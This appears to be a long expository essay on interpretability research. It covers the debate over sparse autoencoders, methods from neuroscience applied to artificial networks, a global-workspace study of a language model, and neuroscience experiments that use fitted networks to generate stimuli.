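In 2023 two groups, led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Hoagy Cunningham, reported using SAEs to find features in language models that were easier to interpret than single units. Bricken's group also noticed *feature splitting*. A small SAE had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The group conjectured that a large enough dictionary might reveal a model's "true features". In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic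 applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists several applications of SAEs from 2024. SAEs helped remove bias from classifiers, exposed misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stopped a model from writing a certain kind of code when there was little labelled data. The paper adds that each study examined a single example in detail and that some compared the SAE with alternatives less rigorously than others. These results made it reasonable to hope that SAEs were recovering the features a model actually uses, and most of the later criticism concerns whether they do.

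### Does a model have one true dictionary?

According to Leask and colleagues, such a vocabulary should be unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Many of these latents improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled no latent in the SAE with 768. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. In all, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in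 the smaller one.

However, a larger dictionary may add combinations of features it could already represent, because these can lower the sparsity penalty. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can give each coloured shape its own, so that a blue square activates only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the two separate latents have a total activity of 2, while the combined latent has an activity of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours an SAE with a "blue square" latent, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

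Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. When a language model was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy, however, because the wrong options were random latents. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and many latents may therefore be only partly combinations.

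Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and still consider SAEs potentially useful. Other researchers have tried to fix the problem with Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the smallest has to reconstruct the activity without help from the rest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is otherwise critical of SAEs, thinks this method made substantial progress against unwanted combinations.

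According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), two SAEs with the same dictionary size that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary substantially. This is a serious problem for any claim that rests on one latent, because another training run might not have produced that latent.

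*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from comparing SAEs from 96 random starts. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the low-dimensional subspaces they spanned did. The three directions at 120 degrees show how this can happen. Turning all three by 20 degrees within their plane changes every direction but not the plane they span. If the data only weakly favour one orientation, different runs will settle on different orientations.

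Hu and colleagues take results like these as a reason to look for explanations at the level that stays stable, the subspace. A subspace is less convenient than a feature, because one can't give it a short label and check which sentences activate it. But it is more likely to be a property of the model than of one SAE run.

### Readable features from random networks

Researchers can't interpret tens of thousands of latents by hand, so they usually have a language model write a description of each one. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score using random transformers as a control, much like the untrained networks used in comparisons with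 the visual cortex.

They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Although the random models can't do anything useful with language, in many settings their latents scored about as well as those of the trained models, and the reconstruction measures were similar too. As a further control, they replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

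The noise control suggests an explanation. In an ordinary random network, the same word always enters as the same pattern of activity, and random layers may preserve much of that regularity. If they do, an SAE can find latents that respond to single words, which are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which is expected if they represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

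A defender of SAEs can therefore argue that the SAE described the network correctly and the score was flawed. Heap and colleagues allow for this reading, since a random network that preserves the structure of its input is still doing a simple computation, which the SAE may describe faithfully. Other evidence also favours SAEs. Bricken's group had found that the scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between the two in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. In a study of networks trained on chess games, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

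I think the criticism of the score still holds. A high average shows that people can describe the latents. It doesn't show that the latents result from training, though many papers had used it as evidence of that.

### Losing to a simple classifier

Without a list of true features, another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a useful task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model. Their baseline was a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples and reads the layer's activity directly. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

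They used about 4,000 requests for training and 3,850 of a different kind for the final test. The test requests came from other collections and included new *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents it could, and it also worked on new requests of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. The SAE did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison,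 which may have prevented some mistakes by the linear probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* supports the same conclusion. Averaged over many datasets, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every setting it examined, and simpler methods could also find the accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority. They still consider SAEs somewhat useful but no longer expect them to transform the field.

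Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe, because a classifier with few inputs isn't necessarily more robust. He sees more promise in using SAEs when nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs. In his own experiment, a person picked out the gender-related latents and removed them, without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks accepts that a much simpler method, deleting gendered words, later did well on the same task, which made his result less impressive than it had seemed.

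One of the post's authors replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs, because it implies they had not found the right concepts. He added that several failed applications, not just this one, had led to the change of priorities.

Marks's objection is convincing for the classifiers with few latents, but it doesn't apply to another test the team ran. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, so the probe could use every direction. On unfamiliar requests, it still did significantly worse than a probe trained on the original activity. The SAE must therefore have lost information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder to read, which fits Leask and colleagues' finding that dictionaries are incomplete.

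By the end of the exchange, the two sides held similar views. Another author compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which find useful groupings in data without establishing that the groupings are real. Marks largely agreed and said he had been using SAEs that way all along. On this view, researchers can use an SAE to form hypotheses about a model but have to test them by intervening, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed the features for Texas.

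### Bringing back the iterations

The single encoder pass may account for some of the missing information. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces it with *matching pursuit*, a step-by-step algorithm from the early 1990s. The algorithm starts with the whole activity as the *residual*, the part still to be explained. At each step it finds the direction that best matches the residual, adds that direction to the description with the appropriate strength, and subtracts it from the residual.

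In the example with two active features, the first two directions match equally well, so the algorithm picks one, say the first, and gives it a strength of 0.5. After the subtraction, the second direction matches best and gets 0.75. Two more steps raise the strengths to 0.875 and 0.94, and further steps bring both close to 1. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also explains that no step can make the reconstruction worse. A user can add steps after training to get a more accurate description.

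*From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that this matters most for features that form a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE works best if all directions are nearly perpendicular. In a hierarchy, the direction for "animal" may be perpendicular to the directions that separate kinds of animal, while those directions overlap with one another. On artificial data with this structure, matching pursuit recovered the overlaps within each level and kept the levels separate. Existing SAEs, including one trained with a hierarchical objective, did not. In CLIP, a model that relates images to text, matching pursuit found features shared by images and text that standard encoders had missed.

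These results support the idea that the activity contains some features that a single linear step can't recover. They come from artificial data and from models that process images, so they don't show whether matching pursuit would close the gap in detecting harmful requests. Better inference also solves only half of the problem that Olshausen and Field posed. In the example, we knew the three directions in advance and only had to work out how active each one was. An SAE also has to learn the directions, and a more accurate encoder doesn't guarantee that two training runs will learn the same ones.

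## Which other methods of neuroscience have been used on artificial networks?

Besides sparse coding, interpretability researchers have borrowed many experimental methods from neuroscience. They measure what excites a unit, damage parts of a network, decode its activity and search it for specialised regions. These methods have the same weaknesses as they do in neuroscience, but complete data on a network often make those weaknesses easier to spot.

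### Tuning curves

A *tuning curve* plots how strongly a cell responds as one property of the stimulus varies. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in a cat's visual cortex that responded most strongly to a bar of light at one orientation, and more weakly as the bar turned away from it.

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata and colleagues made such plots for about ten of the curve-detecting units in InceptionV1. Each plot had a single bump around a preferred orientation, and neighbouring bumps overlapped, which makes a curve's orientation easy to read from the units' responses. For example, if a unit that prefers 40 degrees responds at 0.75 and one that prefers 80 degrees responds at 0.25, the average of their preferred orientations, weighted by response, is 50 degrees. The researchers used this method to trace curves in photographs.

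A tuning curve covers only the property that the experimenter chose to vary. A unit with a perfect tuning curve for orientation might also respond to cat faces, and an experimenter who can record from a cell for only an hour may never find out. Cammarata and colleagues could run one artificial unit on a huge collection of photographs, sample photographs from every level of the unit's activity, and label hundreds by hand. Nearly all the strongest responses were to images with a curve at the right orientation, while many weak responses were to images without one. "Curve detector" therefore describes the unit well when it responds strongly, but less well when it responds weakly.

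### Lesions

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain area does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. The equivalent in a network is *ablation*, in which a researcher sets a unit's activity to zero, or to its average, and measures what gets worse.

Ari Morcos and colleagues used it in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) to test an assumption from neuroscience, that a highly selective cell is an important one. They measured selectivity as

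(m<sub>best</sub> − m<sub>rest</sub>) / (m<sub>best</sub> + m<sub>rest</sub>),

where m<sub>best</sub> is a unit's average activity for its favourite class and m<sub>rest</sub> its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. In networks that classified digits and photographs, this score was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell without the unit.

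Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result later that year but found that it depends on what is measured. Ablating a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could badly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity did help to predict which units mattered to which class. Both findings are unsurprising, because in a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a lesion that makes the network fail completely on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. David Bau and colleagues (2020) gave an example from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Removing four of the 512 units in one layer cut its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, and removing twenty cut it to 53.5 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

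Matthew Leavitt and Morcos then added a term to the training objective to make units more or less selective, an experiment that nobody could run on an animal. Lower selectivity raised one network's accuracy on photographs by more than 2 per cent, and higher selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. A selective unit can therefore matter for recognising its own class even though the network would do as well, or better, if trained without such units.

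A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because other parts of a network can compensate for the loss.

### Decoding

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed that the pattern of fMRI activity in a person's visual cortex can be used to tell whether the person is looking at a face, a house or a shoe, even without the areas that respond most to that category. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied this approach to artificial networks in 2016 by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer.

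A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's activity, which a probe could do only by memorising them. A probe with a hidden layer identified real parts of speech about 97 per cent of the time, but it also got about 93 per cent of the random labels right. A linear probe did as well on the real task but got only about 71 per cent of the random labels right, so its success is better evidence of what the model represents.

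Even a fair probe may read information that the network hardly uses, like the sum of the inputs in the two-input network. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether a model uses a property, with a method they called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe to read a property such as part of speech from BERT, an early language model, removed the direction the probe had used, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. Then they checked whether the model predicted words less accurately. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it worsened the predictions.

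This gap matters for neuroscience too, because much of what neuroscientists know about the content of brain activity comes from decoding. Experimenters cannot yet erase one property from a brain area's activity and leave the rest in place.

### Comparing layers

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that compares two layers, in the same network or in different ones. Let X and Y be tables of the two layers' activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

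CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer's activity doesn't change it.

Simon Kornblith and colleagues (2019) tested linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two representations are, on ten networks of the same design trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while predicting one layer from the other by linear regression did so less than half the time.

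The score can also be badly misleading. If each layer has one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' responses. Suppose one unit responds to four inputs with 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the other with 1, 1, −1 and −1. These responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. Adding a fifth input to which both units respond with 10 raises CKA to 0.91, although their responses to the first four are still uncorrelated.

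Large image networks often contain a block of consecutive layers that all look alike under CKA. Thao Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images that produced very large activity, so the similarity does not necessarily mean that the layers are redundant. CKA can also be too insensitive. Frances Ding and colleagues (2021) found that it barely changed when they deleted many of a layer's weaker principal components, even though a classifier trained on that layer then did worse.

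### Fixed points

Some brain circuits must hold a value steady after the input has gone. To explain how the brainstem keeps the eyes still, for example, theorists use a network whose activity can rest at any point along a line, with each point corresponding to an eye position. They call this a *line attractor*.

David Sussillo and Omri Barak (2013) used the idea to analyze trained recurrent networks. In their method, a computer searches for values of the network's activity x at which ½‖F(x)‖² is zero or very small, where F(x) is the change that the network makes to x. At these points, activity stops changing or nearly does. The network behaves almost linearly around each one, so we can calculate whether a small disturbance will grow or fade.

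Suppose a single unit with activity x has activity tanh(2x) at the next step, where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Its activity stays constant at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so a small disturbance there doubles and the activity moves away from 0. At the other two points the slope is 0.17, so a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.017 in one step. These two stable points let the unit store one bit. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to store three bits, each set by the latest pulse on its own input, and found eight stable points, one for each combination. Unstable points between them governed the switch from one memory to another.

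Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method in 2019 to recurrent networks trained to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. These networks had hundreds of units and were not programmed with a rule for combining words. The researchers found an approximate line attractor in every architecture they tested. Words like "good" moved the activity one way along the line and words like "bad" moved it the other way, so its position represented a running total. The closer the slope along the line is to 1, the longer this total lasts. With a slope of 0.99, 37 per cent of a word's effect remains after 100 more words, while with a slope of 0.5 about a thousandth remains after ten.

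I think this is the most complete explanation any of these borrowed methods has produced, because it covers the algorithm as well as the content of the activity. The researchers could produce it because they had the network's exact equations. To study a brain this way, they would first have to fit a model to the recordings and then trust that the model was accurate. The method also needs activity that feeds back on itself, so it doesn't apply directly to a transformer, whose layers each run once per token.

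### Localisers

The language areas of the brain lie in slightly different places in different people, so Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues locate them separately in each person with a *localiser*, a short scan in which the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network.

In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same kind of material to 18 language models. They measured how reliably each unit distinguished sentences from non-words and picked out the most selective units, at most 1 per cent of the total. Ablating these units caused drastic failures on language tests, while ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did. Using localisers for reasoning and for understanding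 other people's thoughts, the team found specialised units in some models but not others.

The ablation makes this a stronger test than a brain scan, which can't show that an area is necessary. But the ablation doesn't show that the units serve only language. People with severe damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic, which is good evidence that those areas are specialised. A language model receives even arithmetic problems as text, so it is much harder to test whether its units are specialised in the same way.

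### A theory of consciousness as a hypothesis

Neuroscience can also supply a hypothesis about how a network is organised. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested how the models use information and took no position on whether the models experience anything.

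They started from reportability, the usual sign that a person is aware of something. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would alter the model's scores for every token, now or later in the text, and averages the result over 1,000 texts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in that layer. Moving the activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to say "spider" at some point. The *J-space* is the part of the activity that can be rebuilt from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer.

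Researchers can use these directions to swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the model's activity. When the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts, so if "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" 0.5, "spider" becomes 0.5 and "ant" becomes 3. After "spider" and "ant" were swapped, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time.

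The lens picks out directions that affect the model's output, so we would expect them to affect its reports. To test whether these directions are special, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for the same concepts without the lens, by averaging activity over suitable prompts. They split each one into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Task | Variance inside the J-space (%) | Success, J-space part (%) | Success, remainder (%) | Success, remainder with the J-space held fixed (%) |
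|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7 | 59 | 5 | 0 |
| Answering a two-step question | 10–15 | 61 | 28 | 6 |

The naming test counted as a success if the new item entered the model's top five outputs, and the question test did if the new answer came first. The last column is the strongest evidence in the study. The remainder had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space further on.

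A workspace should also be unnecessary for routine processing. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in all these tasks, so this is another case where information is present but only some computations use it.

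Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, reduced performance on two-step reasoning almost to zero in the strongest version. Performance on judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly fell. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working.

The structural tests measured where this workspace lies, how much it holds and how widely its content spreads. CKA between the lens directions of different layers showed three blocks, with the middle one running from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. I would not rely on these blocks alone, given how such blocks can arise in image networks. Other statistics put the boundaries in similar places, but they also came from the lens. In one experiment with a measurement that did not come from the lens, the researchers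 fed the model a blend of two country names and gradually changed the proportions. Activity in the early layers followed the blend smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of the depth it switched abruptly from one country to the other. Workspace theorists call such a switch in the brain *ignition*.

About 25 lens directions were typically active at once, but many were near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. As for broadcasting, the layers' processing units amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads also seemed to specialise in passing J-space content to later tokens. The model noticed a concept the researchers had planted in its activity 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent after they ablated the top 1 per cent of these heads. Ablating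 random heads in the same layers caused no such drop.

### How the workspace claim has fared

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them with the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark, though they had reason to welcome it because they helped to develop global workspace theory. They describe swapping one conscious content for another as something neuroscientists can only dream of. Their first draft objected that the study had not shown ignition and that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items human working memory holds. The tests with blended names and word lists answer part of this. They still see large differences, since the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity while a transformer makes a single pass for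 each token. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space shares its units with the model's other processing.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but are less sure that these form one system. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction might reach the output by separate routes and have little else in common. The lens would still find both, because it selects whatever influences later words. For the same reason, its directions should have unusually wide effects. No one has shown, either, that the rest of the model consists of separate modules for a workspace to connect.

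I think the swaps are good evidence that the model reasons with these representations, but the claim that they form a workspace also needs an account of how information enters it, which Gurnee and colleagues say they don't have. They also point out that the lens can only identify concepts with single-token names, so it probably misses some of what the model uses.

The third commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considers the core claims replicated, though some details did not replicate as well. The blocks of layers were less distinct, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or his team had made mistakes. On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept had taken effect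 in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggested that the model reasons in steps. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are already closely related.

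## What has neuroscience gained from interpretability methods?

Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in a language model. Neuroscientists can't do this in a brain, but they can make such changes in a network that imitates one. They record an animal's neurons while it looks at images, train a network to predict the recordings, and then interpret the network, on which they can run as many experiments as they like. What they find may be true only of the network, so they then have to test it in the animal, and many studies stop before this step.

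In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex did. To model recorded neurons, researchers can therefore take such a network and fit a weighted combination of its units to each neuron. With enough recordings, they can instead train the whole network on the neural data.

### Images made for one neuron

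An experimenter can show an animal only a few thousand images in a session, a tiny sample of all possible images. A computer can search far more widely with a model of a neuron. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the model neuron's response, changes the pixels to raise that response, and repeats. Interpretability researchers do the same with units in artificial networks and call it *feature visualisation*.

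Suppose a model neuron's response to an image of two pixels is their product, x₁x₂, and we fix the contrast by requiring x₁² + x₂² = 1. For the image (0.96, 0.28) the response is 0.27. The slope is 0.28 for the first pixel and 0.96 for the second. If we move each pixel by half its slope and rescale the image to the same contrast, we get (0.82, 0.57) and a response of 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. The traditional method correlates the response with each pixel separately to obtain a linear receptive field. If the pixels varied independently around zero, these correlations would be zero, because a bright first pixel is as likely to go with a low response as with a high one.

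Walker, Sinz and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on five mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They showed each mouse 5,000 photographs while recording more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex (V1). Overnight they trained a convolutional network on the recordings and used it to generate the image predicted to excite each of 150 neurons most. Over the following days they showed the mice these images and other stimuli while recording from the same neurons.

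| Compared with | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the optimised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| The best Gabor filter | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| The best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images had an advantage over photographs, but not an overwhelming one. For 87 of the 150 neurons, responses to the optimised image and the best cropped photograph did not differ significantly. However, the model had picked that photograph from 5,000 new ones, and on average only two photographs in 5,000 drove a model neuron to more than three quarters of its response to the optimised image.

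The comparison with Gabor filters, which are striped edge detectors, is more informative. Many theories of early vision, including sparse coding, predict that V1 neurons prefer them. The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and most neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the Gabor filters. This is good evidence that the standard description is too simple for mouse V1, although the researchers selected neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well.

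Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did a similar experiment in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual system. They used a network trained to recognise objects to generate images that drove chosen recording sites beyond their natural range of activity. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* reports an average gain of about 40 per cent over natural images. In a harder test, the researchers tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most sites, they could do this with little increase in activity nearby, even where the receptive fields overlapped.

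In the same report, the model was nearly 90 per cent accurate on natural images but only about 54 per cent on the synthetic ones. A drop is to be expected, because optimisation pushes a model towards inputs unlike any it was fitted to, and it shows why testing the images on real neurons matters. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* fitted a network to recordings from anaesthetised monkeys and generated images that should make a given cell fire at a chosen rate. The effect of such an image is only a prediction until someone shows it to the animal.

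### A neuron with two halves

An optimised image shows one thing that excites a neuron, but not which changes to the image leave the response intact. For each neuron, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while the model predicted at least 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest response. When they showed these sets to 500 neurons in eight mice, the neurons reached 75 per cent of their strongest response on average. Control images that were closer to the optimised image, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20 produced only 55 to 63 per cent of the response to the varied images. The model had therefore correctly predicted specific changes that the neurons tolerate.

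For many neurons, the 20 images had the same shape in one part of the receptive field and different pieces of a single texture in the other. The researchers tested this description by building new images with the fixed shape on one side and random pieces of the texture on the other. In the mice, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, while images with texture everywhere produced only 31 per cent.

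In about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part also contained finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues point out that this resembles a kind of unit that interpretability researchers had unexpectedly found in an artificial network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same series of articles as the work on curve detectors, describes 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, such as the sharp head feathers of a hummingbird against a blurred background.

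Because the researchers had the weights, they could also work out how the detectors were built. The incoming connections fell into two groups, from units that respond to fine textures and from units that respond to coarse ones. Fine texture on one side excites a detector and on the other side inhibits it, while coarse texture has the opposite effects. The same two groups of units feed detectors of every orientation. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. The researchers found similar detectors in three other image networks, all about 30 per cent of the way through the layers.

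Ding and colleagues started from the responses of their neurons and drew the comparison with an artificial network afterwards, rather than looking for a cell type that the network had predicted. This makes the resemblance more striking in one respect, since they had not designed their stimuli to find it. But nobody had stated in advance what would count as a match, and the match is incomplete. One half of the artificial detector responds to fine detail in general and the other to coarse detail in general, whereas the coarse half of the mouse neuron needs a particular shape.

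The evidence about boundaries also comes from the model. The researchers took bird photographs with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and orientations. For 99.1 per cent of the model's V1 neurons, the crop that excited the neuron most contained a boundary. The stripes on the two sides differed only in width for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. Most simulated simple cells, by contrast, preferred a single set of stripes.

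In these artificial images, the two halves of a neuron's receptive field matched the regions of fine and coarse stripes, regardless of which region formed the bird. The units in InceptionV1 likewise respond to some changes in detail where there is no object boundary. A mouse neuron of this type may therefore provide evidence of a boundary without being a boundary detector. Experimenters would have to test the mouse's behaviour while interfering with these neurons to find out whether it uses that evidence to separate objects from backgrounds.

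### New experiments on an old brain

Walker and colleagues needed thousands of responses from each mouse to train that mouse's model. A *foundation model* learns from many animals first, so it needs less data from a new one. Eric Wang and colleagues published one for the mouse visual cortex in *Nature* in 2025. Serre and Pavlick (2025) report in *From Prediction to Understanding* that it predicts responses in new animals and to new types of stimulus, and that what it learned about each neuron also contains information about the neuron's type, dendrite shape and connections. They consider these matches only partial and far from an account of how the cortex computes.

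Even so, such a model allows some experiments that would otherwise be impossible. The MICrONS researchers had to slice the tissue they recorded from to reconstruct its wiring, so nobody can show that mouse another image. Ding and colleagues could still present new images to a model of its neurons. They first checked the approach in three living mice, using models of neural responses to video to generate varied images. These images drove the neurons to 80 per cent of their response to the best image.

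Researchers used the MICrONS model to test Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that neurons that tolerate more changes in an image get their input from neurons that tolerate fewer. Their index of tolerance is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron's index was on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's. For pairs whose branches ran close together without forming a synapse, the difference was 0.14.

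This fits the proposal, but the effect is small and rests on only 19 sending neurons. A correlation between wiring and tolerance also doesn't show that the wiring produces the tolerance. Researchers could test that by silencing the inputs of a tolerant neuron in another mouse and checking whether the neuron became more selective.

### Proposed circuits in the retina

The studies of V1 mostly examine what a neuron responds to. Research on the retina has gone further into how the response arises, because the retina has few layers and its interneurons are comparatively accessible. Networks trained to predict the responses of ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, also reproduce some well-known responses to artificial stimuli that they were not trained on.

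One of these is the *omitted stimulus response*, in which a ganglion cell that has responded weakly to a regular series of flashes fires a large burst after the series stops. The timing of the burst depends on the interval between flashes. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues used *attribution* to explain this effect. Attribution divides a network's response into contributions from its parts.

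Attribution is easy for the output of the two-input network. A contributes 0.8 and B contributes −0.2, which add up to 0.6. If a further stage squares the output, giving 0.36, we can't read the contributions off directly, because the effect of each unit depends on the other. One solution is to increase the input gradually from zero and average the slope of the final stage along the way. The slope rises from 0 to 1.2, averaging 0.6, so A contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B contributes 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12, which add up to 0.36.

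The retinal network had eight channels in its first layer, each representing a type of interneuron. Attribution showed that three mattered for the burst, one responding to light turning off and two to light turning on. The researchers built a smaller model from these three pathways and used it to explain the burst's timing. When the flashes come more slowly, one of the channels is less active, which helps shift the peak of the burst.

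They also analysed three other phenomena, including the way the retina anticipates a moving object, and attribution led to mechanisms that agreed with earlier explanations. This agreement is a useful check on the method and a reason to take the new circuit for the omitted stimulus response seriously. But the circuit was found in an artificial network. To confirm it, experimenters would have to identify the three corresponding interneurons in a retina and show that blocking each one changes the burst as the model predicts.

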